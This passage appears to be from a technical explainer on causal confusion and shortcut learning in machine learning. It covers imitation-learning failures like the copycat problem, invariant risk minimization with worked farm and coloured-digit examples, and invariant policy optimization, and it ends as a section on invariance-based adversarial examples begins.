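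In the example's recording, the expert is braking in 580 of the 600 frames where the light is on, so the probability of braking given that the light is on is about 97%. If someone instead switches the light on at random moments, the expert will be braking in only 10% of them, which is how often the expert brakes overall. The second probability is written p(A | do(X)), where "do" marks a value set by hand. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can predict the expert's actions correctly under such interventions only if it has identified which inputs those actions depend on.

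A network that never brakes is also unaffected by the switch, so the tester also needs to put a pedestrian (or a dummy) in the road to see whether it brakes.

Passing both tests shows only that a network doesn't follow the light. A braking car also slows down and dips at the front, and the network could use either cue instead. Comparing cars with different dashboards might reveal that the light is a false cue, even without a switch to turn it on or off. Methods for invariant prediction across environments develop this idea further.

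### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the imitator's input. In the Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the policy trained with the number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the policy trained without it, but earned less reward when it played. Across the tasks, policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never performed as well.

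This can happen without a planted clue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using overhead images. Some networks also received a history of the car's positions, which should help because a single image doesn't show the car's speed.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
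| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The networks with history predicted the expert better than those without it but drove about half as far. The ranges for interventions and collisions overlap, so those differences are less certain. The table doesn't show which information from the history the networks used, so causal confusion is a likely explanation but not the only one.

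Even unlimited data may not solve the problem. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this with simulated robot arms and scripted demonstrations that imitate the way people move. The scripts kept producing new demonstrations, so the policies could not simply memorize a fixed set. Policies that saw the last 25 states still fitted the demonstrations better than policies that saw only the current one, but could do worse at the task. Park and Levine leave two explanations open. The policies may be copying the previous action, or a longer input may give them more ways to end up in unfamiliar situations.

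In another experiment, the researchers gave all the policies the same information and only rescaled some of the inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The policies had almost identical training and validation errors, but their success rates differed substantially. The error predicted success better when the researchers measured it in states that the policies themselves had reached, by comparing each action with a fresh plan from the script.

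Their work also shows how a robot's steadiness can mislead a tester. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while policies that chose 25 actions at once and carried them out without new observations did much better. At 50 actions a second, those 25 actions take half a second. If a tester shifted a block during that time, the arm would not react, even if the policy took the block's position into account every time it made a plan.

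### The copycat problem

An imitator can infer the expert's last action without seeing a brake light, because two successive camera frames show how the car moved, which largely reveals that action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green, and then accelerates in every frame. A policy that always repeats the previous action would never start moving on the road, even though it is wrong only once in the recording.

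This is excessive invariance, which a test that altered only the scenery would miss.

Wen and colleagues expect the copycat problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can easily recover past actions from what it sees. They cloned experts in six simulated robot tasks, giving each clone the last two observations. They also trained a separate small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's. Its error was about eight times smaller for the clone than for the expert with a hopping robot, and nearly forty times smaller with a humanoid. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

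The clones with the largest increase in predictability over their experts also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. This fits copying better than another possible explanation, that clones are more predictable just because they move more smoothly than the experts.

Their remedy trains two networks against each other. An encoder summarizes the observations for the policy, an adversary is trained to predict the previous action from that summary, and the encoder is trained to make the prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the expert often does repeat that action. The researchers therefore also give the adversary the correct current action, so that the encoder learns to remove only what the summary reveals about the previous action beyond what the current action already reveals. The method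 requires no further help from the expert and no trial runs, but the designer must know in advance that the previous action is the problem.

With longer histories, that may not be enough. *BPP* (2026) argues that long sequences of observations contain other irrelevant patterns that a policy can pick up, even without past actions as inputs. Its method gives the policy only a few meaningful past frames.

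### Searching for the inputs that matter

De Haan and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which doesn't require knowing the misleading input beforehand. If an observation has n separate parts, the expert's action may depend on any subset of them, so there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Training a policy for each would be hopeless, so they train one network that can act as any of them. For each training example, they draw a random mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, and hide the inputs marked zero. The network receives the masked observation together with the mask:

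π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ means multiplying each input by its own one or zero. Because the network receives information about which inputs are missing, it learns to use whichever ones remain. In the driving example, it learns to rely on the light when the mask hides the road, and on the road when the mask hides the light.

The next step is to find the right mask, which can't be identified from the demonstrations. One way is for the agent to run a whole episode with one mask, record the total reward, and repeat this with other masks. A linear regression then gives each input a weight according to how much more reward the agent earns when it can see that input. In later trials, the agent uses masks that show highly weighted inputs more often. Showing the brake light would tend to lower the reward and showing the road would raise it, so the agent would end up with a mask that hides the light.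 With 30 inputs there are about a billion masks, but the regression has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant.

The other way is to run the mixture of policies, pick out the states where the masks lead to the most disagreement, and ask the expert what to do there. The best mask is the one whose policy agrees most with the expert's answers.

Using trial runs, the search found the true causes in two simple control tasks within tens of episodes. In Pong and another Atari game, the agent did as well as one that had never seen the printed number. The researchers checked the Pong result by replacing the hidden inputs with random values and redrawing the screen. The ball and paddles stayed in place, and only the number changed. Expert queries also identified the right inputs in the control tasks, but did not work on the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreeing with an expert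 is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

The method needs either an expert who can answer questions, or a reward signal and a setting where failure is safe. It also assumes that each input number describes just one factor. If one number mixes the light with the road, no mask can hide the light and keep the road. De Haan and colleagues tested this by replacing the three inputs of a task called MountainCar with mixtures of them. The score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better).

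Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that separated inputs are not required. They prove that how the expert's action depends on its causes can be identified even when the inputs influence one another. This does not fully address the original worry that a single input might mix a cause with a distraction. Still, their method worked with ordinary image features in an experiment. A simulated two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube and pass it from one hand to the other, with six irrelevant cubes always in the same places. When the researchers removed those cubes, the standard policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, but with the mask search it was 82%. The mask search may have worked because each image feature covered a small patch of the picture, so a mask could hide a cube that never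 moved.

The standard policy did even better, at 91%, when trained on scenes with varied numbers of irrelevant cubes, but only if many of those scenes had few cubes, as in the test. Chen and colleagues don't have to guess which variations to include, but they still need rewards from trial runs.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs control over how each demonstration starts, but no rewards or expert queries. They assume that the expert reacts only to inputs that reflect the real state of the system, such as where the car and the pedestrian are. They randomize the starting state, then hide an input if no state variable is statistically related to both that input and the expert's actions soon afterwards. For example, they would hide a brake light that is off at the start wherever the pedestrian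 stands. Under their assumptions, the method never hides a true cause, though it may leave a misleading input visible. Those assumptions also include separated inputs and an expert who reacts the same way over time. The experiments cover only two small control tasks.

### Asking the teacher what matters

People giving demonstrations usually know what they are responding to, and two methods from 2025 use this knowledge. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses an eye tracker to record where people look. For each frame, it builds a map of where the person looked around that time. During training, it penalizes the network for concentrating its activity elsewhere in the image. The finished policy doesn't need the eye tracker.

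On 15 Atari games, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% higher than plain cloning when the previous action was printed on the screen, and 13.0% higher when it wasn't. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of other methods. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, with one trained model per method.

The gains don't always make up for the damage. In the game DemonAttack, plain cloning scored 734 without the printed action and 263 with it, and GABRIL raised the lower score only to 437. The method's theory also assumes that the expert never looks at irrelevant things, which the researchers acknowledge isn't always true. They also say they did not design it for the copycat problem. A gaze map can direct a network to the traffic light, but the network may still repeat its last action.

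Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask teachers to point out the relevant objects. Their example is a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl, each measured from its average position, and suppose the robot reaches for the point

w₁c + w₂b

If the bowl always moves with the cup, then c = b in every demonstration, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. One robot may use only the cup (weights 1 and 0), another only the bowl (0 and 1), and a third half of each. When the cup later moves 10 cm and the bowl stays put, these robots reach 10 cm, 0 cm and 5 cm. All three would still fit any number of further demonstrations in which the cup and bowl move together.

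In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small markers on the important objects and says things like "pick up the cup" while demonstrating. The software blacks out everything else in the images, and the network learns to imitate the actions and locate the markers. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

Dai and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a block that was always on the left or right of a table, then put the block in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from extra training images that showed the block in random places, along with its position. One of the other methods trained on the same images without the positions and still usually failed, which suggests that the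 positions helped.

They also had ten people teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, people gave about eleven ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Even with fewer demonstrations, the robots trained with CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for plain cloning.

### Habits that make a shortcut reliable

In CoinRun, the shortcut existed from the start because the designers always put the coin at the end of the level. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent learning from reward can also create a shortcut through its own behaviour. They call this policy confounding. Their agent briefly sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, then has to walk to the goal of the same colour. It earns +1 for reaching the right goal and −1 for the wrong one.

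At first the agent has to remember the signal. Once it has settled on one route for green and another for purple, it can forget the signal, because its location shows what the signal was. This works as long as the agent keeps to its routes. When the researchers added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one route to the other, it could no longer choose the right goal.

The distinction between observing and setting a variable applies here too. The reward is always +1 when the agent reaches the green goal by its usual route, but if someone places the agent there, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

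Suau and colleagues compared two training algorithms in this maze and two other small grid worlds. PPO learns only from the agent's latest behaviour. Its score on the altered mazes first rose, then fell as the agent committed to its routes. An agent that passes a test halfway through training may therefore fail it by the end. DQN also learns from a store of older experiences, and it kept doing well in the altered mazes. When the researchers cut that store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's score fell too, unless the agent kept taking some random actions.

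Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the icy maze, but it did not help enough in a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. The agent always started near the key, so it already had the key by the time it was well along the corridor, and it could rely on its location instead of its memory. Random steps may not have put the agent far along the corridor without the key often enough for it to learn to check whether it had the key.

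## Coloured digits and training for invariance

If the dashboard light from the driving example is wired to the brakes in some cars and to the headlamps in others, its relation to braking varies between cars, but a pedestrian in the road is a reason to brake in every car. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen based a statistical method, invariant causal prediction, on this idea.

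Suppose rainfall largely determines a farm's harvest, and the harvest determines how much grain is in the barn. If the farmer sells half the grain early, a harvest of a given size leaves less grain in the barn, but a given amount of rain still produces the same harvest on average. In general, the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) summarize the method's assumption that each environment results from interventions on one causal system, and that none of these interventions changes how the direct causes produce the outcome.

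Invariant causal prediction looks for a subset of the measured variables that predicts the outcome equally well in every environment. For each subset, it fits a separate regression in each environment and checks whether the leftover errors have the same distribution in all of them. The method is poorly suited to images because the number of subsets doubles with every added variable, and an image has thousands of pixels. It also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, and pixels don't cause one another.

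### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their method, IRM, splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Let Rᵉ(w∘Φ) be the predictor's average error in environment e. IRM then solves

minimize over Φ and w:  Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

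subject to:  w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every training environment e

The first line minimises the total error. The second requires that no other classifier using the features in Φ would do better than w in any single environment. If Φ includes the grain in the barn, the best way to use that feature differs from farm to farm, so no single w can satisfy the constraint. For the usual error measures, the constraint means that cases with the same features have the same average outcome in every environment.

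The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means solving a further optimization problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ is the whole predictor and w is just a number that multiplies its output:

minimize over Φ:  Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The number w scales the model's output and is fixed at 1. If raising or lowering w slightly would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error with respect to w is not zero there, and the penalty rises. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is 0, IRMv1 becomes ordinary training, which minimizes the total error on the pooled data.

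Researchers commonly shuffle training data so that all batches look alike. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling discards the information IRM needs about which relations varied between sources.

### Rain, harvest and barn

Their linear example fits the farm. Let X₁ be the rainfall, Y the harvest and X₂ the grain in the barn, each measured from its average:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

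Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

One training environment has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. The best linear rule for predicting Y depends on which inputs it uses.

| Inputs | Best rule when σ² = 10 | Best rule when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 1·X₁ | 1·X₁ |
| Barn only | 0.952·X₂ | 0.976·X₂ |
| Both | 0.091·X₁ + 0.909·X₂ | 0.048·X₁ + 0.952·X₂ |

Only the rain rule is the same in both environments. But ordinary training would produce a rule that relies mostly on the grain in the barn, because the amount of grain is a nearly exact copy of the harvest. When σ² is 10, the rule that uses both inputs has a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for the rain rule. In a new environment where σ² is 0.1, the same two-input rule has an error of 0.83, compared with 0.1 for the rain rule. If someone added a million units of grain to the barn, the two-input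 rule's prediction would be off by about 909,000.

The penalty in IRMv1 can be worked out by hand here. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, with half the squared error as the loss, the slope at w = 1 is

σ²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

This has to be zero both when σ² is 10 and when it is 20, which is possible only if the square bracket and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and then a(a − 1) = 0, which leaves two predictors. One always predicts an average harvest (a = 0), and the other uses the rain alone (a = 1). The penalty is the same for both, but the error term is lower for the one that uses the rain.

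Invariant causal prediction would reject even the rain rule, because the rule's errors have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM allows this difference because it compares only the best rule in each environment, not the size of the errors.

### Red and green digits

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so even a rule that identifies every digit correctly gets the label right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. In training, red usually went with label 1 and green with label 0. The colour did not match the label in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second, and 90% in the test environment.

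A rule that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training, more often than any rule based on shape, but only 10% of the time in the test. The label noise gives colour this advantage, since without the noise a network could label every training image correctly from its shape.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
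| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

The network with ordinary training relied mostly on colour. The network trained with IRM was less accurate in training, but it did nearly as well in the test as a network given images without colour.

IRM succeeds here by finding a relation that is stable across environments. It uses the fact that a red image has label 1 about 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while an image of a 7 has label 1 in 75% of cases in both. It never compares the same digit in two colours, as consistency training would. A predictor that used only the relation between digit and label would also have decision invariance, because repainting a red 7 green would not change its answer.

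The trained network only approximates that predictor, and the accuracies allow a rough estimate of how far it falls short. Let a be its accuracy when the colour agrees with the label, and b its accuracy when the colour disagrees. The colour agrees in 85% of training images and 10% of test images, so

0.85a + 0.15b = 0.708

0.10a + 0.90b = 0.669

These equations give a = 71.6% and b = 66.4%, a gap of 5.2 points. Repainting an image turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse, so it would change at least 5% of the network's decisions. The share could be higher, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel. This assumes that the network does no better on its training images than on new ones. For the network with ordinary training, the same calculation gives a gap of more than 90 points.

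The comparison also favoured IRM somewhat. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by looking at results in the test environment. They reran it with random settings for both methods, and IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training. But if a developer had only the training environments and picked the network with the lowest training objective, that network would have a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

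### Unchanged decisions that still depend on colour

Kamath and colleagues also found a case where IRMv1's approximation makes a predictor depend on colour more than ordinary training does. They reduced Coloured MNIST to a shape x₁, a colour x₂ and a label y, each either +1 or −1. In their example, the shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees with the label with probability β, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

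The table gives each predictor's output for a shape that indicates +1. A positive output counts as the answer +1, and reversing both the shape and the colour reverses the output's sign. The loss is half the mean squared error.

| Predictor | Colour matches shape | Colour contradicts shape | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
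| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only a dial for w | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors keep the same answer when the colour flips, so a tester who looked only at decisions would find them equally invariant. All three are also 90% accurate in the test environment. Yet flipping the colour moves the third predictor's output from 0.96 to 0.29, a larger shift than under ordinary training. This predictor resembles the earlier policy that computed 2u + v. If the shape signal were weaker, as with a badly written digit, the colour might decide the answer.

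The algebra shows why more environments don't help. Call the two outputs p and q. The slope of the dial is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)p² + (0.1 + 0.8β)q² = (0.9 − β)p + (β − 0.1)q

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal for two values of β, they are equal for all. Matching the terms that contain β gives 0.8(p² − q²) = p − q, so either p = q or p + q = 1.25. If p = q, the solutions are the always-zero predictor and full IRM's 0.80. If p + q = 1.25, they are p = 0.96 and q = 0.29, or the same pair reversed. The predictor with p = 0.96 is too confident in the training environments when colour and shape match, and not confident enough when they conflict. These errors cancel, so scaling all outputs by the same factor brings no improvement.

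Full IRM rules this predictor out because its w can be any function, including one that could adjust the output 0.29 separately, and the best adjustment differs between the environments. The version with only a dial does not rule it out, and chooses this colour-dependent predictor because it has a lower training loss than full IRM's predictor. Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 does not change this choice. The problem was milder in actual neural networks, where IRMv1 and ordinary training performed about equally well on this version of the task.

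Full IRM can also select a poor predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed environments where two features each have a perfectly stable relation with the label, but no predictor that combines them does. The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second feature, and its loss can rise to nearly 0.5 in other environments. A feature with a stable relation to the label means the same thing in every environment, but it may still be less useful in some of them.

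Finite data cause a further difficulty, because two samples never show exactly the same relation. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues shifted the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point. The only predictor that then met the dial constraint exactly was the one that always outputs zero. The softer penalty in IRMv1 avoids this, but it requires choosing λ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

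### One more environment than there are shortcuts

Rosenfeld and colleagues ask how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a mean, plus random noise. The intended features have the same means in every environment, while the shortcut features' means vary. They prove that, for linear predictors and under mild conditions, IRM's best solution uses only the intended features if and only if there are more training environments than shortcut features.

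IRM's constraint can permit a predictor that relies on shortcut features. Suppose two such features, colour and background, each have noise of variance 1. For images labelled +1, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 in both environments. The best way to use the sum is therefore the same in both, which satisfies the constraint.

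If the intended feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, a predictor that uses it alone is wrong 16% of the time. One that uses the sum of the shortcuts is wrong less than 2% of the time, so IRM's objective favours the sum. In a new environment where both shortcut means are −1, the sum is right only 8% of the time. A third training environment with shortcut means of 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because no weighted sum of the two shortcuts has the same mean in all three environments.

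Images may have hundreds of such features, but developers seldom have hundreds of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for the linear case also requires more environments as the input gets larger, although they found that two were often enough in practice.

Nonlinear predictors can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only the intended features on inputs close to the training data, but also uses the shortcuts on all others. Hardly any training inputs fall outside the close region, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. With 100 shortcut features and one reasonable definition of "close", at most about four training inputs in a million fall outside it.

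In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input falls in the second group, and the predictor behaves just like one from ordinary training. If the shortcuts' relation to the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from a correction that shrinks quickly as the environments move further apart. A tester who altered the shortcuts slightly in ordinary training images would see perfect invariance. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that training would find it.

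### Does IRM beat ordinary training?

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later ran DomainBed, a large comparison of methods for coping with new environments. Kamath and colleagues report that in this comparison ordinary training matched the best methods when it used modern networks and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested why ordinary training might do well. People usually label photographs by looking at them, so the relation between picture and label is much the same everywhere. If a predictor could make no errors in any environment, minimizing the training error is a sensible way to look for it. They expected IRM to be more useful when the label comes from something other than the picture, as when a network has to predict a biopsy result from an X-ray. Label noise creates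 a similar situation in Coloured MNIST, because the digit doesn't fully determine the final label.

A common defence of IRM is that the benchmarks' environments were not diverse enough. If the colour disagreed with the label 20% of the time in both training environments, no method could learn from them that colour is unreliable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for a linear model with Gaussian noise. They measure diversity by a number γ, which is larger when the shortcuts' behaviour differs more between environments. The number of examples needed per environment is then proportional to

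k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number that carry the stable relation, and E the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed in each, so the total stays the same. Doubling the diversity divides the total by four.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. But their formula applies only if the differences between environments cover every direction in which a shortcut could vary. That requires more environments than shortcut dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Diversity therefore reduces how much data is needed but doesn't remove the need for many environments, unless the shortcuts have some simpler structure.

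Their image experiments support diversity more clearly than they support IRM. In their version of Coloured MNIST, which isn't comparable with the original, greater diversity raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ordinary training. On photographs of faces and of birds, IRM's lead shrank from six points to one or two in the settings they call more diverse. But they had also removed the shared bias towards the shortcut in those settings, so ordinary training was less likely to learn it.

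### When the stable relation is hard to find

Zhou and colleagues also argue that IRM may fail because the search is too hard, even when the data contain enough information. They construct a problem with many inputs, a few of which together have a stable relation with the outcome. Another input is a shortcut whose strength differs between environments. A program that tries every combination can find the right one from a moderate amount of data, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

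Zhou and colleagues then prove that any fast algorithm for this problem could also solve a second one, which involves finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data and which they assume is too hard for fast algorithms. They motivate this assumption with related problems that researchers widely believe to be hard, but they do not derive it from those problems. The result concerns the worst case, and they list several conditions that make the search easy, such as shortcuts whose correlation with the outcome visibly changes between environments.

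In simulations with 20 inputs, 4 of them stable, exhaustive search had only 4,845 combinations to try. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search. With 1,000 inputs, 10 of them stable, there would be more than 10²³ combinations.

### Shortcuts in text

The most favourable recent evidence for IRM comes from language. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three collections of text in three ways. In the first, the label determined which extra word they inserted. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected examples so that an existing feature of the text usually accompanied the label. Each shortcut varied in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test.

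IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether a book review was helpful and the label determined the inserted word, ordinary training scored 11.7% in the test and IRM scored 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training because it no longer benefited from the shortcut. A small difference between the environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, but it could not do so when there was no difference.

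They also tested IRM on a bias that already existed in a collection of online biographies. Some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, so a classifier can use gender to guess a profession. They resampled the biographies so that 99% matched the typical gender for their profession in one training environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the association in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised the average accuracy from 43% to 79%. It helped most with similar professions, where other clues are weaker, but its accuracy for attorneys and paralegals was still only 47%.

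A third experiment tested directly whether IRM's training on environments also makes decisions more invariant. The researchers inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then gave the classifiers each test review with no name, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the misleading name.

| Test review | Ordinary training | IRM with a strong penalty |
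|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Fitting name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Learning from environments made the classifier less sensitive to edits of a single review, but somewhat less accurate on unedited reviews. The effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled in these averages, so IRM's remaining sensitivity may be greater than the table shows. A weaker penalty kept overall accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training, but removed much less of the dependence on names.

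In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only one linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which leaves little room for the kind of nonlinear predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues also designed the environments to expose the shortcut they were studying. They cite an earlier study in which using naturally occurring text genres as environments had limited benefits. IRM therefore seems to work when someone already suspects a shortcut and can arrange data in which its strength varies, which is a narrower use than discovering unknown shortcuts.

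### Invariance and truth

Choosing the environments is also a problem for philosophers who define objectivity in terms of invariance. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) draws on Robert Nozick's view that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or measuring instrument. Lopez-Paz argues that language models learn what is probable in their training text, which can differ from what is true. If someone added "The capital of France is Berlin" to that text often enough, a model would repeat it. A person would reject the claim, however often one source repeated it, because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers all contradict it.

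The farm example supports part of this argument. The rain rule describes how the harvest comes about, yet its training error is much higher than the barn rule's.

But the definition is incomplete until someone specifies which transformations are allowed. Nozick says that science works this out gradually, by revising its list of facts and its list of transformations together. Lopez-Paz accepts that the evidence favouring IRM over ordinary training was limited, and that there is no general method for specifying the transformations. For example, a developer who treats hospitals as environments assumes that any relation that differs between hospitals is spurious. If the hospitals treat different kinds of patients, the developer could discard a real relation.

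Lopez-Paz suggests applying the idea to a language model after training. The model would answer a question from several perspectives, such as those of three medical specialists, and then extract what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, it should decline to answer. The essay reports no experiments with this procedure, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges that one model's perspectives are not independent sources. If an error appears throughout the training text, every perspective may repeat it, and their agreement would not be evidence that the answer is true.

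### Invariant policies

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) extends IRM to agents that learn from reward. The goal is a representation of the agent's observations for which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. The formula is the same as IRM's, except that it maximizes reward instead of minimizing error.

To solve this problem, the method gives each environment its own policy, and the agent always acts on the average of these policies. Each policy is trained in turn to increase the reward that the average earns in its own environment, while the others stay fixed. Under some technical assumptions, training can converge only when no policy can further increase the reward in its own environment, and the average is then an invariant policy.

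In one experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. In the test, ordinary reinforcement learning earned an average reward of 0.80 across ten training runs (standard deviation 0.12), and the invariant method earned 0.85 (standard deviation 0.03). The averages are close, so the main gain was fewer bad runs.

The benefit was clearer in a control problem where the agent received 1,000 irrelevant numbers along with the useful ones, mixed differently in each environment. After training in ten environments, the agent trained the ordinary way scored 68.8 in a new one, and the agent trained with the invariant method scored 43.2 (lower is better). A controller that could see the true state directly scored 32.1.

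In the third experiment, a simulated robot learned to open doors with little or no hinge friction and was then tested on stiffer ones. On the stiffest doors, it succeeded 81% of the time with the invariant method and 78% with ordinary training, a small difference given how much the runs varied. The robot's technique differed more. It learned to hook the handle properly in all five runs with the invariant method, but in three of the five runs with ordinary training it pushed with the outside of the hook, which works on a loose door but is less reliable on a stiff one. Both methods would have succeeded in a test on loose doors alone.

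In principle, a policy needs an invariance constraint only if the agent cannot observe everything that affects the reward. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly. Driving slowly always earns a reward of 0.5, while driving fast earns 1 on a dry floor and −1 on a wet one. Half the floors are wet, and each corridor has a warning lamp. If the robot can sense water, its best policy in every building is to drive fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones, whatever the lamp does. A robot that has learned the best action for each observation will then do well everywhere without a special method.

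If the robot can't sense water, the lamp becomes useful, but how useful depends on the building. A robot that drives fast only when the lamp is off earns 0.65 on average in a building where the lamp correctly indicates a wet or dry floor 90% of the time, and −0.15 in one where it is right only 10% of the time. A robot that always drives slowly earns 0.5 in both, so this invariant policy gives up 0.15 in the first building to avoid a larger loss in the second.

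This reasoning assumes that training has covered every observation the agent will meet. The agent in the key experiment could see where the key was, and the key's colour had no effect on the reward, but the agent had never seen a grey key. The game represents colours as numbers, with 0 for red, 1 for green and 5 for grey, so a network trained only on 0 and 1 could respond to a 5 in ways that training had never corrected.

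## Classifiers that stay fixed when the digit changes

Most adversarial examples expose excessive sensitivity, where a faint pattern that people don't notice makes an image classifier change its answer. Invariance-based adversarial examples expose the opposite error, excessive invariance, where the classifier keeps its answer even though the altered picture now shows something different.

Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for picture x, and O(x) the answer people would give. If the classifier was right about x, an altered picture x* shows

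excessive sensitivity if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and O(x*) = O(x)

excessive invariance if f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x)

Defences against excessive sensitivity train a classifier to keep its answer, which may make excessive invariance more likely.

### Different pictures, identical scores

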